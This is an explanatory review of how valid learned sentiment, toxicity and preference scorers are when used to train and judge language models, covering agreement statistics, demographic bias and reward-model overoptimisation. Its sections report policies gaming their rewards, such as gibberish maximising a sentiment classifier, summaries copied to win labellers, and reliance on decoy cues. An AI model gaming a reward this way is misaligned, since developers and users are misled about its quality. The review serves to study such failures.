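# The measurement validity of learned sentiment, preference and quality scorers used to train and judge AI

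## What a learned scorer is and what makes its scores valid

A learned scorer is a machine-learning model that takes a text or other output and returns a number or a verdict, such as how positive a film review is, how toxic a comment is, or which of two answers a person would prefer. AI developers use scorers in training, to determine which behaviour a language model learns to repeat, and in evaluation, to decide which of two systems counts as better. People could do both jobs, but far more slowly and expensively.

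Nobody can observe helpfulness or quality directly. Social scientists call such an attribute a construct, and they expect evidence that any number meant to measure it does so. A scorer's numbers may not track the construct, and even if they do, they may stop tracking it once developers train a system to raise them.

### Classifiers, reward models and LLM judges

A classifier sorts texts into categories that its makers fixed in advance. They collect texts, have people label each one (positive or negative, toxic or harmless), train a model to predict the labels, and use the model's probability for one category as the score. Perspective API, a public service that rates text for toxicity, works this way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, used it to check whether training had made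 the models' output less toxic.

A reward model learns from comparisons. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues then took a language model, removed its last layer, and trained the rest to output a single number that is higher for the preferred answer in each pair. The model is called a reward model because they later used that number as the reward when training InstructGPT.

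An LLM judge needs no training of its own, only a prompt that asks a general-purpose language model to do the grading. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes judges that score one answer at a time, choose between two, or rank a list. They may work with or without a reference answer, and may also explain their verdicts. Developers also use LLM judges to supply rewards, or to label the pairs from which a reward model learns.

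### How comparisons become scores

One reason to collect comparisons instead of ratings is that it can be hard to gauge from ratings how well a rater is doing. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which trained early reward models for sentiment and for summaries, first asked people for ratings from 1 to 10, but ran into this problem and switched to having them pick the best of several texts.

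A choice produces only a winner, though, and training needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. It assigns each answer one hidden strength, *r*, and makes the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depend only on the difference between the two strengths:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

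The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and differences of 1, 2 and 3 give 73%, 88% and 95%. To fit a reward model, developers minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the choice people made. This loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the other answer and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower.

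Only the differences between scores matter in the formula. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no predicted preference. So a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself, and comparing scores for answers to different prompts is unreliable. Because each answer gets a single number, the formula also can't represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. And the 73% is the model's estimate of what people prefer, which may be miscalibrated. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) recalibrated the probabilities from openly available reward models against half of the data before using them, out of concern that they were overconfident.

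### Two ways of using a score

The simplest use of a learned scorer is best-of-n. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) drew *n* summaries of a Reddit post from a language model, scored each with a reward model, and kept the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model itself unchanged. A larger *n* makes the selection stronger and moves the output further from what the model would ordinarily write. That distance, measured as KL divergence, is exactly ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. It is 1.2 for *n* = 8 and only 5.2 for *n* = 512, so best-of-n is a fairly gentle form of optimisation.

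In reinforcement learning, the policy (the model under training) writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. Without a constraint, it can lead the policy to produce strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drift from the starting model. The policy is trained to maximise the score minus β times the natural logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability the policy now gives the answer divided by the probability the starting model gave it. If training has made an answer ten times more likely, the penalty is 2.3β. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single style of output and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. When the penalty is too small,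 people's actual preference for the policy's answers falls even as the reward model's predicted preference rises.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores given to a prompt's answers, while reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between them. If the starting model writes two answers equally often and their scores differ by 1, then at β = 1 the best possible policy under the penalty writes the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. Doubling every score raises this to 88% without changing the ranking. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) concludes more generally that two reward models can agree on the ranking of every pair of answers and still train different policies. A test that checks only rankings will miss this difference.

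### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a score is across repeated measurements. Validity is how far the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of its construct, for a stated use. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this distinction from the social sciences to computational systems. One of its examples is a New York teacher with 26 years' experience who received 6 out of 100 from a statistical model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. A teacher's effectiveness doesn't change that much in a year, so the score was unreliable, and an unreliable score can hardly be valid. But a reliable score can still be invalid. A program that counts words, for example, gives the same result every time but would be a very poor measure of helpfulness. Chehbouni and colleagues describe random error as a problem of reliability and systematic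 error as a problem of validity.

A reward model returns practically the same number each time it processes the same text, so running it twice is not a useful test of consistency. A better test changes something that should not affect the result, such as the order in which a judge receives two answers. Agreement between scorers can also be misleading. In *TaP* (2025), three doctoral students who compared 300 pairs of responses agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, while different language models doing the same task agreed more than 90% of the time. The models may share habits from similar training data, in which case they would agree on the same mistakes.

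Showing that a score is valid takes more kinds of evidence. Jacobs and Wallach list seven and argue that validity is a matter of degree that no single test can settle. The table applies their list to a helpfulness score.

| Kind of validity | The question | Example for a helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | A clear, correct answer outscores a blank one. |
| Content | Does the score cover the whole construct, and nothing else? | A score that rewards politeness and ignores factual errors fails here. |
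| Convergent | Do the scores agree with established measures of the same construct? | The score ranks answers much as careful expert graders do. |
| Discriminant | Do the scores pick up other constructs by accident? | The score does not rise with length when the extra text adds nothing. |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict related facts that played no part in building them? | Users who receive higher-scoring answers finish their task more often. |
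| Hypothesis | Do the scores bear out well-founded beliefs about the construct? | A model with the product manual at hand outscores the same model without it. |
| Consequential | What follows when people act on the scores? | Training on the score yields an assistant that helps people more. |

Most of the evidence developers offer for a scorer is convergent, meaning it shows that the scorer's verdicts match human ones. This evidence is useful, but how useful depends on how valid the human verdicts are. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It counts arrests as if they were crimes, so its scores would probably correlate well with those of other tools that do the same.

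They also distinguish predictive validity from the routine machine-learning practice of testing a model on data held back from training. Testing a reward model on held-back preference labels shows how well it predicts preference labels. Finding out whether its scores also predict that users got their problems solved requires separate data on those outcomes.

Content validity is difficult to establish for helpfulness because people understand the word differently, and the same team may define it differently at different times. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labelling training data. For the final evaluations, they told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, since those were what the team really cared about. The evaluation therefore measured a different construct from the one the reward model had learned. The team openly reports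 this difference, which is about as much as one can ask when people disagree so much about what helpfulness means.

### Pairwise accuracy and Cohen's kappa

Reward models are usually judged by pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer people chose. Random guessing would get 50%. The same reward model can be much more or less accurate depending on the pairs, because some pairs are harder to judge. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another on about 80% of comparisons between a model's summary and one a person had written, but on only about 65% when both summaries came from the same trained policy.

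Raw agreement also flatters raters who give the same verdict most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce and divides by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each pass 90% of answers and agree on 90% of them. If they passed answers at random at that rate, they would both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Out of 100 answers, both raters pass 85, both fail 5, and each fails another 5 that the other passes. Each rater rejects only half of the ten answers the other rejects, which is a rather poor result if the goal is to catch bad answers, despite the 90% agreement.

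Kappa can mislead in the other direction when a sample contains almost nothing to reject. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was exactly 0, because chance alone would produce the same agreement when one rater accepts everything. That kappa is not evidence that the annotators could not do the task. Interpreting agreement therefore requires the raw percentage, kappa, and how often each rater gave each verdict. When raters choose between two answers in random order, chance agreement is about 50%, so 70% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.40.

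### The ceiling set by human disagreement

If people disagree about which answer is better, no scorer can match all of them. Suppose one answer in each pair really is better, and each annotator picks it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If they agree on 70% of pairs, *p* is about 0.82. A scorer that always picked the better answer would then get about 82% on a test that uses one annotator's labels, and the missing 18 points would be the annotator's errors.

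The calculation assumes that each pair has a right answer, that annotators err independently, that they are equally good and that all pairs are equally hard. Unequal skill matters least. An annotator who is right 95% of the time and one who is right 72% of the time also agree on 70% of pairs, and their average accuracy is 84%. Unequal difficulty matters a great deal. If 40% of pairs are obvious to everyone and the other 60% are toss-ups, annotators again agree on 70%, but the best any scorer can do is also 70%, because no scorer can beat chance on the toss-ups. Real data will fall between this case and equal difficulty, so an agreement rate of 70% implies a ceiling between 70% and 82%.

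A rough check of Stiennon and colleagues' figures suggests that much of the disagreement between their annotators was ordinary error, at least on the summary comparisons with enough shared labels to test. On those comparisons, taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, so voting should have raised agreement with the researchers to 78% if all pairs were equally hard and errors were independent. It would have changed nothing if the disagreement came entirely from toss-ups. Researchers who discussed the comparisons with each other agreed about 95% of the time, though some of that may be deference.

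The most worrying assumption is that annotators make errors independently. If they share a preference for long answers, they will make the same errors and still agree with each other. A scorer that learns this preference can score above 82% against their labels without measuring the construct any better.

Other preference data show similar or lower agreement. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts compared 5,651 pairs, mostly on the merits of long research reports. Three experts judged each pair, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, more on law and less on the arts. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence in conversation, three annotators agreed on the better reply only 57.6% of the time, with kappas from −0.02 to 0.23, though they agreed 74.6% of the time on a yes/no item. Agreement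 that low on the better reply makes it doubtful that a single right answer exists.

| Comparisons | Agreement between two people, which is also the lowest possible ceiling | Ceiling if all pairs are equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, annotators who supplied training data | 72.6% | 84% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, separate annotators | 77.3% | 87% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, training data | 72% | 83% |
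| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | 71.4% | 83% |
| *AttuneBench* | 57.6% | 69% |

Researchers often treat the rate at which annotators agree as the ceiling on a scorer's accuracy. The team that worked on research reports took 71.4% as a practical upper bound and concluded that their model, at 65.7%, had closed most of the gap and that its remaining errors were largely due to ambiguous pairs. That conclusion holds only if annotators disagree almost entirely on pairs that are toss-ups. If all pairs are equally difficult, the model was 17 points below the ceiling. The InstructGPT reward model's results can be misread in the same way. It predicted its own annotators' choices 72.4% of the time, nearly the rate at which they agreed with each other, and those of annotators whose labels it had not seen 69.6% of the time. It did about as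 well as another annotator would have, but that may still be some way below a perfect scorer.

A panel of several raters gives a better criterion, provided that agreement with the panel is calculated carefully. *TASTE* (2026), a set of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphics, had five raters judge each pair and reports that a single rater's accuracy against the panel was 74.1%. It sensibly recommends printing such a ceiling beside any model's accuracy. But its formula counts the rater's own vote as part of the majority, so 74.1% is only about five points above the 69% that five people tossing coins would get.

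People are not always consistent in their own judgements. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated their choices three days later, without seeing their earlier ones, and picked the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that some apparent disagreement between people comes from each person's judgement changing from one day to the next.

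### The audit distribution and the policy-induced distribution

All of these figures describe a scorer on a particular collection of prompts and answers, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. They contrast it with the policy-induced distribution, which pairs the prompts users send with the answers a given policy writes. Whenever training changes the policy, the policy-induced distribution shifts towards answers the scorer rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake.

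Suppose a scorer is perfect except that it gives an enormous score to one worthless answer in every thousand. In a test on random pairs, this flaw lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice. With the same scorer, a worthless answer wins less than 1% of the time in best-of-8 selection but 40% of the time in best-of-512, because there is a 40% chance that at least one such answer appears among 512 draws, and its score guarantees that it is selected.

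Stiennon and colleagues saw a milder version with ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE agreed with human choices about 57% of the time on summaries from models that had only imitated human examples. On summaries from the policy they had trained with human feedback, it agreed about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while their reward models still agreed 62% of the time. Some of ROUGE's fall must come from the pairs getting harder, since people also agree less about two summaries from one trained policy. But a developer who had checked ROUGE only on the earlier models would have had no warning that it was useless for comparing the new summaries. Lamparth and colleagues note that benchmarks for reward models normally have this weakness, because their answers do not come from the model that a developer is about to train.

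## Sentiment and toxicity classifiers used as rewards

Developers usually validate a sentiment classifier by measuring its accuracy on held-back text of the same kind they trained it on. They often use film and product reviews because the writer's star rating serves as the label, so no one has to label the reviews by hand. *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?* (Anand and Getzen, 2024) uses a well-known collection of 50,000 IMDb film reviews.

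We can infer little from that figure about how the classifier handles other text. The IMDb reviews are all strongly positive or strongly negative, so testing on them doesn't measure how the classifier handles a lukewarm remark or a sentence with no sentiment, though the classifier will score both. Reviews are also unusual in that the writer states a verdict, whereas a story can be happy without anyone in it calling anything good.

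The probability that a classifier outputs indicates how likely a text is to be positive or toxic, not how positive or toxic it is. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) make this point about Perspective API in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. A comment that scores 0.7 isn't necessarily more toxic than one that scores 0.5; the classifier is only more certain that it is toxic. A developer who uses a sentiment classifier's probability as a reward therefore trains the policy to write text that is clearly positive, which may not be the most positive text.

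### Names and gendered words

A sentence's sentiment score should not change when only the name of the person in it changes. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) introduced the Equity Evaluation Corpus to test this. The corpus contains 8,640 short sentences made from eleven templates, such as "The conversation with [person] was [emotional word]". Four of the templates express no emotion, for example "I saw [person] in the market". The person is either a gendered phrase ("my daughter", "my son") or a first name common among African Americans or European Americans.

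A 2018 contest included these sentences as a second test set, and the teams learned its purpose only afterwards. Fifty teams submitted 219 sets of predictions. Each set contained scores from 0 to 1 for one of four emotions or for valence, meaning how positive the text is overall. The table shows how many submissions consistently gave one group higher scores.

| Attribute scored | Higher for women | Higher for men | No significant gender difference | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No significant difference by race |
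|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Valence | 22 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

About three quarters of the submissions showed a consistent gender difference, and 85% showed a consistent race difference. The race results closely followed a stereotype, with most systems rating the same sentence as angrier, more fearful, sadder, less joyful and less positive when it contained an African American name.

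The average differences were at most 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, though changing a single word moved one system's score by 0.34. Kiritchenko and Mohammad leave open whether a difference of 0.03 matters in practice. It could matter a good deal in training, because the reward favours the same version every time. Suppose the starting model writes two versions of a sentence equally often and their scores differ by 0.03. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes the higher-scoring version 57% of the time, and with β = 0.03 it does so 73% of the time.

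The systems that showed no significant difference between genders were not necessarily fair, because a test of the average difference can pass a scorer that is erratic. On the anger task, changing the gender moved these systems' scores by about 0.04 on average, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for the systems that failed the test, but the changes went in both directions and cancelled out. Most of the systems that passed also did badly on the contest's ordinary tweets.

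Kiritchenko and Mohammad could not trace the biases to a cause because they didn't know what resources each team had used. But their own baseline, which learned only from single words in the contest's training tweets, also showed small differences, so some of the bias must have been in the labelled data.

Researchers can use the same substitution to study text that a language model writes. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, write 1,000 continuations of a sentence about a friend who is a baker and 1,000 of the same sentence about an accountant. Google's sentiment service rated the baker's continuations as more positive. To measure the gap, they compared the share of continuations scoring above each possible cut-off between 0 and 1 for the two jobs. The average difference was 0.13,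 or 13 percentage points.

A gap like this could come from the language model, from the sentiment scorer, or from both. Huang and colleagues therefore also collected human ratings, which correlated strongly with their automatic measures. Classifier errors could also affect one of their remedies, which uses a sentiment classifier during training to make the two sets of continuations more alike. They acknowledge that the remedy can work only as well as the classifier does.

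Developers now often ask a general-purpose language model for the sentiment score instead of training a classifier. Recent audits of such models disagree about how much names matter:

- Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, collected 1.9 billion data points and found that models favour left-wing politicians over right-wing ones and Western countries over the Global South. Larger models were more biased.
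- Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six models to fill a blank with one of two first names. The models preferred white, popular and less stereotypically male names, but how much depended heavily on the sentence.
- Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, changed only the applicant's name in hiring, lending and medical triage cases. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests, while merely being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect they measured.

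The last two audits examine bias in choices and decisions, not sentiment scores, but they suggest that finding no bias on one task is poor evidence that a model is unbiased on another. A developer who wants sentiment scores from a language model should run the name swap on that model, with the prompt and kind of text they plan to use.

Direct comparisons of these scores with human ones are often small. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 fragments of text and agreed with the model 70% to 80% of the time, about as often as with each other. Seeing the model's labels could have inflated their agreement with it, but agreement dropped only slightly when they labelled without seeing them. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) had GPT-4o rate how strongly short responses expressed an emotion. For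 joy, GPT-4o's ratings correlated more strongly with those of another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.84), than with the average of two human annotators (0.74). The two annotators' ratings correlated at 0.88 with each other.

Asking a model for a numerical score also creates problems that asking it for a category does not. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) predicts that such scores will be compressed and the distances between them distorted. This may be harmless when the scores are used only to rank texts, but reinforcement learning also uses the distances.

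### A review classifier in place of a person

A learned reward is usually hard to check against its criterion because the criterion is human judgement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* avoided this problem in a mock task by using a sentiment classifier in place of human labellers. The team, at OpenAI, trained the classifier on Amazon reviews and had GPT-2 continue excerpts from novels. Whenever the method called for a human choice, they used the continuation that the classifier scored as most positive. They trained a reward model on these choices, then used it to train the policy. Because the classifier's score was the true reward, they could compute the true reward of anything the policy wrote.

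With 20,000 to 60,000 choices between texts as training data for the learned reward, the policy scored nearly as high on the classifier as one trained on the classifier directly. So these choices carry enough information to reconstruct a fairly complicated score, even though no single choice reveals the score.

However, the mock human was unrealistically easy to learn from because its labels were always consistent. When real people chose the most positive of four continuations, two of the researchers agreed about 60% of the time. Agreement involving the hired labellers was only around 40%, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

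The reward model's success also did not mean that the classifier was a good judge of happy fiction. The team trained another policy directly on the classifier, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Its continuations had an average reward of about 8, which corresponds to 99.97% certainty because the reward was the log odds of a positive review. The policy wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily" after each of three quite different excerpts. Adding a bonus for varied output produced different gibberish with the same average score. Testing the classifier's accuracy on held-back reviews could not have revealed this problem, because nobody writes reviews like that.

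With the penalty in place, the policy trained with the classifier wrote readable text, but people still didn't like it much. The team trained another policy on 5,000 choices by human labellers, who were told to pick the most positive and happy continuation. Labellers preferred its output to that of the classifier-trained policy in 77% of 1,024 test excerpts. The samples suggest this was because the classifier-trained policy wrote like a satisfied customer rather than a novelist. Given a scene in a hall with two hearths, it had a character announce, "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." The policy trained on human choices had the characters smile at each other.

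The comparison somewhat favours the human-trained policy, because the same labelling workforce, following the same instructions, supplied both the training and the evaluation data. The team calls such evaluation perilous, since it shows that the policy fits the labellers' choices but not that those choices capture what anyone really wanted. Still, the classifier-trained policy had a good chance of being judged happier, and it lost to a policy trained on only 5,000 choices about the right kind of text, even though its classifier had plentiful data from another kind.

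The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. One night a bug reversed the signs of both the learned reward and the drift penalty, so training pushed the policy towards the lowest scores while keeping its English natural. It soon produced only explicit text, whatever the prompt. The low end of the reward depended more on a rule about offensive content than on mood, so it would be wrong to interpret the reward there as a scale from sad to happy.

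### Labellers who rewarded copying

The human labels themselves were flawed in the same paper's summarisation experiments. The team trained policies on 60,000 human choices between summaries, for Reddit posts and for news articles. It kept collecting choices as each policy changed, so the reward model did not depend only on the original model's output.

Labellers preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% of the time on news. But the policy mostly copied text instead of summarising it in its own words. It took 71% of its sentences whole from the source text on Reddit and 98% on news. Labellers slightly preferred a program that returns the first three sentences of the text, choosing its output over the policy's in 55% of comparisons on Reddit and 60% on news.

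The first of the team's two explanations is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The labellers' instructions penalised inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries made only claims that the source supported, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on the reference summaries. On this account, the labellers followed their instructions, and the resulting summaries were accurate but dull.

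The second explanation is that the labellers used copying as a shortcut. Spotting a sentence copied from the article is much faster than checking a paraphrase, so labellers could work quickly by looking mainly for copied sentences. The team uses this to explain why labellers preferred copied text even to summaries written by people. The Reddit result is weak evidence for this explanation, since some of the human-written summaries were jokes (one reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic"). The 84% on news is stronger evidence. The team concluded that the labellers had evaluated a different notion of quality from the one it wanted, and that the team had failed to notice this in time.

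A reward model that agreed more closely with the labellers would not have helped here, because it would only have reproduced any preference they had for copying. In the mock task the criterion was correct by definition, which real labelling cannot guarantee.

### Film-review classifiers and the cues a policy learns

Small versions of GPT-2 with an IMDb classifier as the reward have become a convenient setup for studying this kind of training, because the classifier is free, the runs take little compute, and the score reliably goes up. In Anand and Getzen's experiment, the average score on new prompts rose from 0.27 to 0.80, even though almost every weight vector they examined kept practically the same direction. These scores come from the classifier used as the reward, so the increase shows that the training worked but not whether a reader would find the text more positive.

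Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, used the same kind of setup to test which cues a policy learns to use. In one task, each prompt begins with a rating out of 10, and the policy earns reward for positive text if the rating is above 6 and for negative text otherwise. In training, the word "review" appeared before every high rating and no low ones, so a policy could earn full reward by using the word alone. In the test prompts, the word and the rating no longer went together.

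They ran several tasks with different pairs of cues and measured how easily a simple classifier could detect each cue from GPT-2's internal representations. When the training prompts gave no reason to prefer either cue, policies tended to rely on the one that was easier to detect. Adding prompts that contained the decoy without the real cue could correct this. Such prompts had to make up 1% of the training prompts in a task involving the words "film" and "movie", 5% in the rating task, and 50% in a task that depended on counting spaces. In the space-counting task, the policy did worse on prompts where it should have written positive text. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to act as if the real cue were never there and to write negative text every time.

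A perfectly accurate sentiment scorer would have led to the same result, because the training reward was the same whichever cue the policy used. The percentages won't transfer to a modern system, since the models were tiny, each had only one planted decoy at a time, and the researchers discarded runs in which training failed on the simplest prompts. Still, the experiments separate whether the score is right about the text from whether the policy has learned to earn it for the right reason, a distinction that is easy to miss when the reward is rising.

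### Toxicity scores after strong detoxification

Perspective API defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. It was trained on online comments to help websites moderate forums. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering on it at Google's Jigsaw unit, said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it to evaluate their models' output and clean training data. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) sorted 223 research papers by how they used the service and found 61 that evaluated language models with it and 29 that used it to filter training data.

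Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, asked what happens when developers push such scores very low. They started with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters and tried three methods of detoxification, separately and together:

- They removed documents that Perspective scored above a threshold from the training data. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.
- They drew up to four continuations for each prompt and kept the first that a separate toxicity classifier rated as almost certainly harmless, or failing that the lowest-scoring one.
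- They steered the model's internal state, as it wrote, away from text that a third classifier predicted would be toxic.

All three methods optimise a system against a learned scorer. None is reinforcement learning, though the second is close to best-of-4. Together they greatly reduced toxicity as measured by Perspective. The usual benchmark draws 25 continuations of a prompt and counts a failure if any scores above 0.5. With toxic prompts, the failure rate fell from 87% for the original model to 8% with all three methods combined. With harmless prompts, it fell from 44% to 1%.

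Human raters confirmed that the methods reduced toxicity somewhat. At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per setting, and on average they found the models with lower Perspective scores less toxic. High scores, however, often did not match the human ratings. Perspective's score is meant to be calibrated, so at least three quarters of the texts that score above 0.75 should be toxic. After strong detoxification, raters judged most of the continuations in this range to be harmless.

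Some of this would happen with any imperfect classifier. Suppose one flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If a fifth of a model's output is toxic, 92% of the flagged texts are toxic. If detoxification cuts toxic output to 1%, only 31% of the flagged texts are, although the classifier hasn't changed. As detoxification removes more toxic text, false positives make up a larger share of what is flagged, and a developer who keeps trying to lower the score ends up mostly suppressing harmless text.

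The errors on harmless text were systematic. Among continuations that scored above 0.5 from the model with the strictest data filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Earlier research had linked this kind of error to training data in which words for minority groups appear disproportionately often in abusive comments. Some other errors occurred because the benchmark cuts every continuation off after 20 tokens, which can leave the first few letters of an innocent word looking like a swear word.

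The filters also changed what the model could write about. Welbl and colleagues measured this by loss, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. The strictest filter raised loss everywhere, to about the level of a model a third the size, but it raised loss more on some texts than others. The original model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, while the filtered model was worse on those about female actors. Among ethnic groups, loss rose most on sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. Loss also rose more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in white-aligned English. The original model was already worse at African American English, which made up only 0.07% of its training documents.

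The score and human raters disagreed most clearly on dialect. When tweets in African American English served as prompts, the original model failed the benchmark 72% of the time, compared with 59% for white-aligned English. After filtering, the rates were 22% and 14%. Human raters found no such gap, judging on average 11% and 10% of samples toxic before filtering, and 2% and 4% after. There were only 100 samples per condition, and the raters had no special instructions about dialect, so the study could have missed a small difference. But a developer who relied on Perspective would have concluded that the model was markedly more toxic in response to African American English, which the human ratings don't support.

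This kind of harm can fail to show up even in the loss figures, as Welbl and colleagues show for filters that act on finished text. If a filter accepts any given text with probability at least ε, the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens can rise by at most −(ln ε)/*n*. For example, a filter that rejects 99% of texts that mention women would raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most 4.6/100, or 0.046, compared with an ordinary loss of about 2.4. The loss would look normal even though the model would almost never mention women. A small gap in loss is therefore not evidence of fairness, although a large gap is good evidence of bias.

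Jigsaw will run Perspective only until 31 December 2026 and stopped taking new usage requests in February, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It cites falling demand for a standalone tool as a reason and offers no help with migration. From January 2027, nobody will be able to score a new model with Perspective and compare it with the published results, and any replacement will need new human ratings of the text it will score.

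## Predicted and true reward as optimisation increases

In OpenAI's mock sentiment task, a classifier defined the true reward, so the researchers could compute it for anything the policy wrote. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the same method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to measure how the true reward changes as a developer optimises a policy harder against a learned scorer. The scorer's output is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls.

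### A reward model in place of people

Tracking human preference through a long optimisation run would take an enormous number of labels. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They defined its score as the true reward and called it the gold reward.

The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers written by a language model, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred. The team used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the other 10,000 for testing. They optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores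 to a standard deviation of 1.

The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With larger proxies, the gold reward reached higher values and fell more slowly. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, they barely beat chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, whereas training on 8,000 different ones did.

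A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than a smaller one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. Weak evidence also suggests that proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, but this does not settle whether benchmark accuracy predicts training results.

### How far best-of-n moves a policy

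Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, in nats. KL divergence is the log probability ratio used in the drift penalty, averaged over the answers the optimised policy writes.

For best-of-n, the divergence follows from *n* alone. Let *u* be the share of the starting policy's answers that a given answer outscores. For a single draw, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of *n* draws falls below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *u*ⁿ, so selection multiplies the probability of an answer at *u* by *n*·*u*^(*n* − 1). For the selected answer, ln *u* averages −1/*n*, and the average logarithm of the multiplier is therefore

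KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For *n* = 16, this gives 2.773 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats. Even 60,000 draws give only 10 nats.

The formula is exact only if the policy never writes the same answer twice and the scorer never gives two answers the same score. If a policy always wrote the same answer, for example, the divergence would be 0 no matter how many answers a developer drew. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, therefore treats the formula as an upper bound. The difference between the formula and the actual divergence should be small for long answers, which rarely repeat word for word.

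### The fitted curves and their peaks

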